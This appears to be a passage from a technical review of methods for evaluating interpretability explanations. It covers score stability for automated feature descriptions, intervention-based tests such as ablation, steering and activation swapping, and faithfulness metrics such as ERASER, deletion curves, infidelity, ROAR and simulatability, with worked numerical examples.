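The two models' mean scores rise and fall together even though their features differ, so the cause is probably something the experiments share, such as a random seed that selects passages from the same positions in each list. Van der Ben and colleagues write that mean scores are stable in most conditions while the scores of individual features change. This holds across corpora, where Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69, but not for mean simulation scores across draws.

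Such shifts distort the ICC. Suppose three features score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in one draw and 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4 in the next. Their order and the gaps between them are unchanged, but the formula above gives an ICC of 0. Another version, the consistency ICC, ignores the shift and would be 1 here. Liljequist and colleagues advise against the first version when all the scores in a measurement shift together.

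The consistency ICC for simulation across draws is about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, based on a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations. Scores for individual features were therefore unstable even apart from the shifts. At 0.12, an experimenter would have to average about 22 draws per feature to reach an ICC of 0.75.

### Which features rank highest

Researchers often pick a few high-scoring features to study or to steer a model with, so they need to know whether another run would select the same ones. Top-k Jaccard overlap measures this as the number of features in both runs' top-k lists divided by the number in at least one. With N features, the overlap expected by chance is about k / (2N − k), and lift is the observed overlap divided by this value.

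For the 239 Pythia features in the draw experiment and k = 10, chance overlap is 10/468 = 0.021. If two lists share only one of their ten features, the overlap is 1/19 = 0.053 and the lift is 2.5, which could be mistaken for a clear success.

Across draws, the lift for simulation was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, no better than chance. Across paraphrases, the lift for detection was about 43 on both models, so roughly nine of the top ten features stayed the same. A good ICC doesn't guarantee a stable top ten. Across explainers on Pythia, detection had an ICC of 0.75 but a lift of only 2.6, or one shared feature. Detection scores come in steps of 0.05, so many features have equal scores and the top ten also depends on how the software breaks ties.

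In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found much steadier rankings. He used simulation to score the descriptions of 49 GPT-2 features on both short snippets centred on the strongest activation and longer passages cut at random. The mean score fell from 0.48 on the snippets to 0.33 on the passages, but the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. Unlike van der Ben and colleagues, Chen kept each description fixed and had the simulator, a commercial model called Jev, predict every token. This contrast suggests that simulation can rank features fairly consistently, at least with one scorer and one autoencoder.

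Choosing the best of several descriptions for one feature was harder. When Chen split a single set of text in half, the best-scoring description differed between the halves about as often as it did between the two different sets.

Work on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, supports the same conclusion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), circuits found on resampled data had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.56, while paraphrasing the prompts gave more stable results.

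### Pipeline variance and architecture variance

To compare the sources of variation, van der Ben and colleagues used a variance decomposition. It treats each score as an overall mean plus separate random contributions from the feature, the pipeline choices and the architecture, and estimates the variance of each. The shares for simulation and detection, in percent, are:

| Metric and model | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
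|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection, Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection, Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

For fuzzing and purity, architecture accounts for at most 1%. The paper's main finding is that the four pipeline choices together outweigh architecture for every metric on both models. The exact percentages are less certain, because the paper's text gives somewhat different ones. The shares add up to about 100% without counting differences between features, so they don't describe all the variation in scores. They also depend on which alternatives the experimenters chose. For example, leaving out source code would probably have reduced the share for corpus.

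The finding is a strong argument against comparing scores across papers with different pipelines. It matters less for comparing two architectures within one study, because a shift that affects both cancels out. Pythia's and Apertus's mean simulation scores each varied by about 0.6 across draws, but differed from each other by less than 0.07 within any one draw.

The differences between architectures may also be larger than the paper suggests. It reports them as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. On Pythia, the largest difference was −0.44, between two architectures' simulation scores, and the same pair differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing. On Apertus, the mean detection scores were 0.700 for one architecture and 0.619 for another, with standard deviations of 0.152 and 0.055. These figures give a d of about 0.7, which is medium to large on the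 paper's own scale, although the paper describes all the differences on Apertus as small.

### Similar descriptions with different scores

A cheap way to look for instability would be to check whether repeated runs produce similar descriptions. van der Ben and colleagues tested this with cosine similarity and BERTScore, and it failed. On Pythia:

| Part changed | Cosine similarity | BERTScore | ICC, simulation |
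|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Draw | 0.89 | 0.87 | −0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Descriptions from different draws were more alike than those from different explainers, but their simulation scores were much less consistent. For one feature, three draws produced the description "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the description hardly changed, the difference in simulation scores must come mainly from the test passages or from randomness in the scorer.

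The similarity measures also detect changes in descriptions poorly. One Apertus feature received descriptions about titles and headings, phrase endings, passive constructions and assembly code in the four corpora, but the average cosine similarity between them was 0.81.

### Repeatable scores that are still wrong

A metric can be stable but wrong. Detection is scored here as an AUC, which falls only slightly when a description is too broad, so "animals" would get a high score in almost every sample for a feature that responds only to dogs.

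Oikarinen and colleagues ran their extra-labels test on one image classifier with 1, 3, 10 and 100 random sets of labels per unit. Using more sets barely changed the result for AUC, which fell for only 27% to 29% of units each time, while F1 fell for 99.7%.

Chen found a different problem with fuzzing in data from Neuronpedia, the public website of feature descriptions. In test items for 500 GPT-2 features, 91% of the active examples had the strongest activation exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, regardless of the description, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive examples) of 0.98. The language models that had scored these items reached 0.84. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and when the marked positions in the inactive examples are random, the rule's balanced accuracy falls to 0.88,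 compared with 0.84 for the models.

This shows that a high fuzzing score, however stable, is weak evidence that a description is good. It doesn't prove that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few items where it gave the wrong answer. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

### A stability check and a reporting checklist

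van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers run an evaluation several times, changing only one factor, before they interpret its scores. The default factor is the draw, because it is the cheapest to repeat. A metric passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and its top-k lift at least 2. In their own draw experiment, all four metrics fail the ICC requirement on both models. They describe passing as a minimum condition for comparing scores, not as a guarantee of validity.

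The lift threshold is too lenient for a top ten from about 240 features, because one shared feature is enough to pass it. The number of shared features would be easier to interpret. Researchers could also report the consistency ICC alongside the ordinary one, to separate shifts that affect every feature in a draw from changes in individual features.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies a related check to the descriptions themselves. It resamples the probing set with replacement, runs the labelling method on each new sample, and records how often each concept comes up. This measures how sensitive the descriptions are to the choice of sample, but it can't make up for relevant inputs missing from the probing set, such as the cow missing from the pet unit's six images.

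The reporting checklist asks for five things:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The scorer should be on this list too. Van der Ben and colleagues used only one, so their results don't show how much a different scorer would change the scores. They cite earlier work in which smaller scorers gave lower detection and fuzzing scores.

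## Testing descriptions by changing activations

A description can predict a unit's activations perfectly and still be wrong about how the unit affects the output. A neuron in a language model has input weights, which determine how active it is, and separate output weights, which determine what it adds to the model's later computations. Similarly, a sparse-autoencoder feature has one set of weights that computes its activation and a separate direction that it contributes. In both cases, what activates the unit and what the unit contributes can involve different concepts.

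Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a unit that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes the concept of war. This combination favours phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The description "competition in business" would probably predict the activations well, but anyone who amplified the unit to get more text about business would get text about war. The description "war" states the effect correctly but could predict the activations poorly, because the unit might be inactive on a passage about a real battle.

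### Zeroing, averaging, amplifying and swapping

Four interventions are common. The last column gives the result that would support the claim that this unit promotes war.

| Intervention | New activation | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting to zero | 0 | "War" becomes less likely where the unit was active |
| Setting to the mean | The unit's average over a dataset | The same |
| Amplifying | A multiple of the activation, or a fixed high value | The model writes more about war, even after a neutral prompt |
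| Swapping | The unit's value on another input | The output shifts towards what the other input would produce |

Setting a unit to zero tests whether the model's output on a given input depends on that unit. This works well for sparse-autoencoder features, which are zero on most text. But if a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, it is never zero, and the output may change only because later layers receive an unfamiliar value. Replacing the activation with its mean, 5, is safer in this case. The mean is no better than zero for a neuron that is always either 0 or 10, because the neuron never takes a value in between.

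A unit can be important even if setting it to zero has little effect, because another unit may compensate. Suppose the model's score for the word "war" is 5, and the unit contributes 2 of this. If setting the unit to zero makes a backup unit switch on and contribute 1.8, the score falls only to 4.8. Setting both units to zero would lower the score to 3, showing the first unit's full contribution of 2.

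Amplifying a unit can produce effects that the unit doesn't have at normal activation levels. Strong amplification can also make the output repetitive or meaningless, in which case the test is weak evidence about whether the description fits the unit's ordinary behaviour.

Swapping in a unit's activation from another input uses a value that the network does produce, although its combination with the other activations may be new. A swap also tests a more specific prediction than setting the unit to zero. If a unit represents years, zeroing it might only disrupt an answer about a year, but swapping in its value from an input about another year should produce the answer for that year.

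### Swapped values in GPT-2 XL

The best of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL had an average F1 of only 0.56 in one test by Huang and colleagues in 2023. They also tested the descriptions by swapping activations between prompts. In their example, the model correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", records the neuron's activation, and inserts it while the model processes the first prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task.

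The test requires tasks that the model always solves, so that a wrong answer can't come from the model's own mistakes. Huang and colleagues wrote two tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and people's names. About 80,000 descriptions, or 27% of the collection, were about these concepts. For each task, the researchers filled a template with at least 30 different words or numbers and formed 256 pairs of prompts. Their metric, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs for which the swap produces the expected answer.

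A network may spread a concept over many neurons, so they swapped groups of neurons together. They ranked the neurons by the score of a description about the concept, and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%. They compared this ranking with two others:

- a random order
- an order based on how well each neuron's activation separated words for the concept from other words in the test prompts

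On most tasks, using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. Neurons chosen by descriptions about numbers did better than random ones, but still far worse than those chosen by the activation ranking.

In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in the ranking by activations accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer, so neurons that affected the answers did exist, and the descriptions failed to identify them. Failing on two tasks still does not prove that a description is false. Huang and colleagues point out that "numbers" could describe a neuron that detects a number or one that compares two numbers, and only some tasks would depend on each.

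They also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as expected. This is evidence against single neurons as units of explanation at least as much as against the descriptions.

### Descriptions based on outputs

The descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL were based only on text that activated those neurons, which probably explains why they described the neurons' effects poorly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead give the explainer information about the output, in two ways.

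VocabProj multiplies the unit's direction **v** by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens:

w = W · LayerNorm(**v**)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and w contains one score per token. For example, suppose the direction is (1, 0.5) and the matrix has the rows (2, 1) for "war", (0, 1) for "bank" and (−1, 0) for "peace". Without the rescaling, the scores are 2.5, 0.5 and −1, so the unit promotes "war" and suppresses "peace". A language model writes the description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Computing the scores takes only one matrix multiplication, but it ignores all the layers between the unit and the output.

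TokenChange includes these layers. It fixes the unit at a high value on 32 random passages and records the tokens whose scores change most on average. This makes it an intervention, whereas VocabProj uses only the weights.

To evaluate a description of a feature, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify the feature at four levels and have the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at each level, which gives 12 short texts. They make two more sets of 12 by amplifying two random features, and GPT-4o mini tries to pick the set that matches the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

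Amplifying different features to the same activation value can barely affect the model's output for one feature and ruin it for another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore choose values that give a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the amplification changes the probabilities of the next token. If pᵢ is a token's original probability and qᵢ its new one, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) over all tokens. For example, if the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. Fixing the divergence makes the three sets more comparable, but it controls the change only for the first new token, so a text of 25 tokens can still become incoherent later.

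They tested thousands of sparse-autoencoder features from three models and 2,560 neurons from a fourth. Descriptions based on activating text were usually better at predicting which sentences activate a unit. Output-based descriptions were better at identifying the amplified text, and the gaps were often large, up to 15% to 30%. Combining all three kinds of information worked better on both tests than using any one alone. For Gemma-2, the gain over the best single method was 6% to 10%.

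The one exception was for the neurons, where the method that best predicted activations writes several descriptions from activating text and keeps the one with the best simulation score. This method still did worse than the output-based methods at identifying amplified text, so choosing descriptions by their simulation scores doesn't make them accurate about outputs.

The judge in this test could succeed just by matching words. If a description lists "war" and "battle", and the amplified text repeats "war" many times, the choice is easy even if the text makes no sense. This probably favours output-based descriptions, because the explainer wrote them from the tokens that the unit promotes. The description "large bridges over water" could also pass for a unit that promotes the word "bridge" in every sense, including the card game. An experimenter can check for this by hiding the description's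 words in the texts and running the judge again. If the judge's accuracy falls to a third, it was relying on those words.

Two randomly chosen features are also easy distractors. A judge that can tell "war" from "cooking" and "tax law" might still confuse it with "sports rivalry".

### Measuring how often a concept appears

Puri and colleagues measure how much an intervention increases the share of texts about the described concept. The model continues 50 random passages by 30 tokens each, with the unit's activation multiplied by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 or 50. A judge model then rates whether each continuation expresses the concept. Let R₀ be the share that does when the unit is at zero, and R_max the highest share at any setting:

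causal score = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

Suppose 4% of the continuations are about war with the unit at zero, 28% at a factor of 10 and 10% at a factor of 50. The score is (0.28 − 0.04) / 0.96 = 0.25. It would be 1 if every continuation at some setting were about war.

In the language model Gemma-2 2B, neurons had average scores between 0.009 and 0.025, depending on the layer, while sparse-autoencoder features averaged about 0.17. Some of this gap may come from differences in the strength of the interventions. For a neuron, the factor multiplies its activation on the passage, so a neuron that is almost inactive there remains weak even at a factor of 50. For a feature, the factor multiplies the highest activation found in the whole dataset, so the result can be up to 50 times that value, far outside the normal range.

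In a comparison of description methods, a list of the ten words that a feature promotes most scored an average of 0.29, while descriptions based on activating text, including Puri and colleagues' own, averaged 0.21. This result, from a different test, supports Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding. The word lists were worse at producing text that activates the feature, with a clarity of 0.38 compared with 0.57 for Puri and colleagues' descriptions.

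Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether the continuations are grammatical or meaningful, and that the score works poorly for units that suppress a concept. For example, if amplifying a unit lowers the share of texts about war from 4% to 0%, and no other setting raises it above 4%, the score is 0.

Taking the best of several settings also inflates the result. Suppose a unit has no effect, and each continuation has a 4% chance of expressing the concept, whatever the setting. With 50 independent continuations per setting, the expected score is about 0.04 instead of 0. The inflation is smaller for rarer concepts. The neurons' averages are low enough that they could be mostly noise of this kind.

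*Semantic Regexes* uses a variant of this score to test descriptions in a structured language. In this language, a description can specify, for instance, any time of day followed by exactly "p.m.". The model continues ten random passages with the feature at zero, and again with it at 1, 10 and 100 times its highest recorded activation. GPT-4o mini rates each continuation on the same three-point scale as for purity, and the score again leaves out partial matches. The test covered 100 features per layer, with these average scores:

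| Descriptions | GPT-2 | Gemma-2, 16,000 features | Gemma-2, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured language | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary language, from 20 examples with marked tokens | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary language, from 5 examples with listed activations | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

For effects on the output, these results don't support the paper's conclusion that the structured descriptions are on par with ordinary language. The structured descriptions scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower than the better ordinary-language ones on all three sets of features. Scores varied widely between features, with standard deviations of 0.40 to 0.46, but with more than 1,000 features per set, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The paper tested for equal performance and found it on some of the other metrics, but it reports no such result for this one.

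The structured descriptions may be no less accurate, despite the gap. The judge is less likely to accept loosely related text when a description gives an exact pattern, and the paper notes that language models sometimes misread the new notation.

The scores are also much higher than the averages of about 0.2 that Puri and colleagues found for features of the same model. The two studies used different layers and different maximum strengths. With only ten passages, one changed verdict moves a share by about 0.1, so choosing the best setting inflates the score more than it would with more passages. Causal scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the settings match.

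### Directional derivatives for image classifiers

In a related approach, Yamauchi and colleagues, whose method explained a "brambling" prediction by the bird's orange plumage, estimate how a phrase affects an image classifier's prediction. They linearly map the classifier's feature vector for an image, **z**, to CLIP's image space, where texts also have vectors. For a phrase such as "orange mottled plumage", they find the direction in which a small change to **z** would most increase the similarity to the phrase, and scale it to length 1.

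The directional score is the rate at which the class score g changes along this direction **v**:

directional score = ∇g(**z**) · **v**

Here ∇g(**z**) is the gradient, the list of rates at which g changes with each coordinate of **z**. If the gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6), the directional score is 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36. A step of length 0.1 in that direction should therefore raise the class score by about 0.036. A negative directional score means moving towards the phrase would lower the class score.

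This is a local estimate rather than an intervention, because computing a derivative doesn't change any activation. The derivative gives the slope at one point, and the slope can change further along. For example, suppose a step of length t changes the class score by 0.36t − 0.2t². The derivative at the start is positive, and a step of length 1 raises the score by 0.16, but a step of length 2 lowers it by 0.08.

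Yamauchi and colleagues therefore also move the feature vector by six finite steps, from 1% to 32% of its length. They measure how much the classifier's confidence rises when the vector moves towards the phrase (insertion) and falls when it moves away (deletion), and add up the changes over all six steps. The confidence depends on the gap between the class's score and that of its strongest rival. For one classifier, a ResNet-50 pretrained with a method called DINO, the averages over 1,000 images and three phrases per image were:

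| Choice of phrases | Directional score | Share of negative scores | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from the same list | −0.58 | 77% | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.24 | 41% | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| TEXTER | 0.39 | 33% | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| FaithTrace, their method | 1.18 | 5% | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Text-To-Concept and TEXTER, the two earlier methods, had positive directional scores on average, but moving towards their phrases lowered the classifier's confidence. One likely reason is that the directional score ignores other classes. A step towards "small bird" could raise the score for "brambling" but raise another finch's score even more.

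FaithTrace was guaranteed to lead on the directional score because it selects the phrases with the highest directional scores from a list of about 130. The test with finite steps is a fairer comparison, although the steps follow the same directions. FaithTrace also leads on finite steps, which suggests that the derivative is a useful guide to the effects of moderate changes.

The random phrases had a deletion score of 0.10, the same as Text-To-Concept's. Moving the vector away from almost any phrase seems to lower the classifier's confidence, perhaps because large changes in any direction disrupt the evidence for the predicted class. A positive deletion score is therefore evidence for a phrase only if it clearly exceeds the score of random phrases.

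These metrics also assume that the direction represents the phrase. To check this, Yamauchi and colleagues generated images to match the changed feature vectors. In their examples, the direction for "vibrant blue plumage" produced blue, feather-like textures. The method may also reveal a classifier's mistake. In one case, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, and FaithTrace's explanation was "wetland habitat". Most training images of that heron show wetlands.

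### A control with random directions

Any strong enough change to a network alters its output, and a lenient judge may find the described concept in the result. Researchers should therefore repeat each intervention with random directions in activation space, using the same prompts, judge and range of strengths. If they score a description by its best result across several strengths, they must score each random direction the same way.

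Suppose a unit's causal score is 0.21, and the scores of 19 random directions average 0.05, with a maximum of 0.12. If the unit were no different from a random direction, it would have only a 5% chance of scoring highest among the 20. A score of 0.21 would mean much less if several random directions had reached 0.20.

The random directions should also disturb the output about as much as the unit does. Directions of the same length can differ greatly in their effect, so it is better to match the Kullback–Leibler divergence they cause in the output, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do for their random features. Random features are also useful for testing whether a description fits this unit better than other units, whereas random directions are used to test whether the effect requires a learned unit at all.

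Another check is to give the judge one unit's amplified texts with a different unit's description. If the judge often reports a match, the descriptions are too vague or the judge is too lenient. In Yamauchi and colleagues' test, the random phrases are only a partial control, because language models wrote the whole list to fit the predicted class. Testing random directions in the classifier's feature space would show how much of the insertion and deletion scores comes from the size of the steps alone.

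## Faithfulness of explanations for a single prediction

An explanation of a single prediction may mark the parts of the input that mattered most or give reasons in words. Most tests of such explanations change the input or the explanation and then run the model again. They don't change activations inside the network, as some tests of unit descriptions do.

### Removing and keeping the marked words

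DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two widely used scores for explanations that mark words. In both, p is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full input:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the marked words)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(marked words only)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that the model relied on should make it less confident. Sufficiency, more clearly called the "sufficiency gap", should be low, because those words alone should be nearly enough for the prediction.

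Suppose a model labels a film review as positive with a probability of 0.90. Without the marked words the probability is 0.35, and with only those words it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and the sufficiency gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Both results are good, because comprehensiveness should be high and the sufficiency gap should be low.

An explanation can score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness when the input is redundant. If a review contains both "superb" and "moving", and either word is enough for the prediction, an explanation might mark only "superb". The predicted class could have a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.87 with only "superb", and 0.88 with "superb" removed. The sufficiency gap is then 0.03, which is good because a smaller gap is better. Comprehensiveness is only 0.02, which is poor because a higher value is better, and it is low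 because the explanation leaves out "moving".

An explanation can also get a perfect sufficiency gap of 0 by marking the whole review, so comparisons need to control for the number of words marked. DeYoung and colleagues either mark as many words as people did on average for the dataset, or compute the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average them. If removing these tokens lowers the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.55, the average comprehensiveness is 1.22 / 6 = 0.20. The divisor is six because the formula also counts the case where no tokens are removed.

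They also scored random rankings of the words. These are the results for film reviews, where the last column measures agreement with the words that people marked (as the area under the precision-recall curve):

| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
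| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Attention weights, which a model uses to combine information from different tokens, agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. On a fact-checking dataset, they were barely better than random, with a comprehensiveness of 0.037 compared with 0.034 for random and the same sufficiency gap. Choosing a method by its agreement with people would therefore have favoured plausibility over faithfulness.

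LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on many altered versions of the input. Its good results are partly expected, because the test also measures predictions on altered inputs.

Some systems avoid the problem by having one model select a few snippets and a second model predict from those snippets alone. DeYoung and colleagues consider such explanations faithful by construction. This is true of the second model, which has no other input. But the snippets don't explain why the first model, which has access to the whole text, selected them.

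### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, researchers often remove pixels gradually instead of all at once. The deletion score in *RISE* (2018) works in three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by the importance that the explanation gives them.
2. Set a fixed number of the most important remaining pixels to zero, record the probability of the class, and repeat until no pixels are left.
3. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

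For the deletion score, a low area under the probability curve is good because it means the probability fell quickly as the most important pixels were removed. The insertion score starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a high area is good.

Suppose the probability is 0.90, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0 when 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels are removed. The area under the straight lines joining these points gives a deletion score of 0.29. If the probability during insertion is 0, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90 at the same steps, the insertion score is 0.66.

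*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an example in which the predicted class changed early in the curve, when only about 4% of the image's pixels were covered. The same approach works for other outputs. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaces the class probability with the similarity between the original detection and the model's output on the altered image.

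*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp importance maps score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion, where scattered pixels add useful secondary information. The paper prefers deletion because deletion starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black image, far from any real one. This is a good reason to trust the beginning of the deletion curve, but the end of the curve is just as far from a real image and counts equally towards the area under the curve.

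### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so doubling every importance value changes nothing. Infidelity also tests the size of the values. Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, treat an explanation as a prediction of how far the output will fall when the input changes:

infidelity = average of (**φ** · **I** − [f(**x**) − f(**x** − **I**)])²

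Here **φ** lists the importance values, **I** is a change subtracted from the input **x**, and f is the model's output. The average covers all the changes the experimenter considers meaningful, and lower is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds a minus sign to make higher values mean greater faithfulness, so readers need to check which version a paper reports.

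Take the review in which "superb" and "moving" are each enough for a positive prediction. Removing either word leaves the output unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 0.6. Suppose the experimenter tests all three removals:

| Importance of the two words | Error, first removed | Error, second removed | Error, both removed | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.06 |
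| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

No pair of importance values gives an infidelity of 0, because the effect of removing both words isn't the sum of their separate effects. The best values also depend on which changes the experimenter chooses. Values of 0 would be perfect if the experimenter removed only one word at a time, and values of 0.3 would be perfect if the experimenter always removed both. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing explanation methods can be seen as minimizing infidelity for some set of changes. Comparing methods by infidelity therefore favors the method whose own changes most resemble those in the test.

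### Inputs unlike the training data

All these tests run the model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, such as photographs with grey patches or reviews with missing words. If the probability falls, it could be because important information was lost or just because the input is unusual.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still present, so the first classifier must have failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

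They therefore proposed retraining after removal, which they call ROAR:

1. Compute the importance of every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace the most important 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on each altered training set, and measure their accuracy on the altered test set.

The faster the accuracy falls, the better the explanation method. By this measure, the basic methods tested did no better than random rankings. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine many noisy estimates, clearly did better.

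Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the explanation describes. ROAR measures whether a network can still learn the task without the removed pixels, not whether the original network used them. Suppose a classifier recognizes terriers by the sofa they lie on, and an explanation correctly marks the sofa. When all the sofas are removed, a new network can learn to recognize terriers from the dogs themselves. Accuracy then stays high, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score.

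Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has a similar ambiguity. They created data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the class, and ranked the other 12 as most important. Removing those 12 quickly lowered accuracy without retraining, but with retraining, accuracy fell only once they started removing the four informative features. They conclude that retraining correctly exposed the worst possible ranking. However, all 16 features shared a large random disturbance. A linear model can use the 12 features to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the other four, so the original model probably did rely on the 12. A retrained model could use the remaining features for the same purpose.

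Retraining can also favour certain methods for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR and a related metric are persistently biased towards blurry importance maps.

A claim about one particular network seems better tested on that network, with only small changes to the input. Removing 5% of the input disturbs it far less than removing 90%. Removing a random 5% for comparison also shows how much of the fall in the network's output any removal of that size would cause.

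### Simulatability and leaked answers

A written explanation often mentions nothing that an experimenter can delete. One alternative is to test whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do. This property is called simulatability, and the observer can be a person or another model:

simulatability = accuracy with the input and the explanation − accuracy with the input alone

The observer predicts the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the observer predicts 60 of 100 answers from the inputs alone and 85 with the explanations, simulatability is 0.25.

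The weakness of simulatability is that an explanation can score well by stating the answer, without revealing anything about the model's reasons. If every explanation were "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no", the observer would predict all 100 answers correctly and simulatability would be 0.40, the highest value possible here.

Hase and colleagues introduced a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020). They also give the observer each explanation without the input. If the observer can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone, the explanation leaks the answer. They compute simulatability separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two values with equal weight. For example:

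| Explanations | Number | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| All | 100 | 0.60 | 0.89 | +0.29 |

The plain score is 0.29, and the adjusted score is (0.40 − 0.15) / 2 = 0.125. The adjustment shows that the explanations were misleading when they didn't give the answer away.

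Giving the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight also makes the score noisier. One changed prediction among the 20 non-leaking explanations moves the adjusted score by 0.025, but one among the 80 leaking explanations moves it by only 0.006. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the average is undefined. Leaking isn't always a fault, since a good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious.

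Neither version tests whether the classifier used the stated reason. The explanation "It has a wiry coat and a square muzzle" would help an observer predict the label "terrier" even if the classifier had used only the sofa in the image.

### Predictions for changed inputs

A false explanation is much less likely to pass the test if the observer has to predict the model's answers to other inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues proposed this test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) and called it counterfactual simulatability. In their example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer who believes this explanation expects the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" too. If the model answers "no", the explanation has failed to describe its behaviour, even though "no" is correct.

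They measure two properties:

- Precision is the share of new questions on which the model's answer matches the observer's expectation. It counts only questions for which the explanation leads the observer to expect a particular answer.
- Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions. It is high when the explanation applies to many different questions.

Suppose a language model writes ten new questions and the explanation implies an answer to eight of them. If the model being explained gives the implied answer to six of those eight, precision is 6/8 = 0.75. If three questions have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the mean similarity is 0.8 and their generality is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

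Both values are needed because an explanation such as "Golden eagles can fly" might have a precision of 1 only because it applies to a few nearly identical questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that explanations from large language models, including GPT-4, had low precision, and that this precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations.

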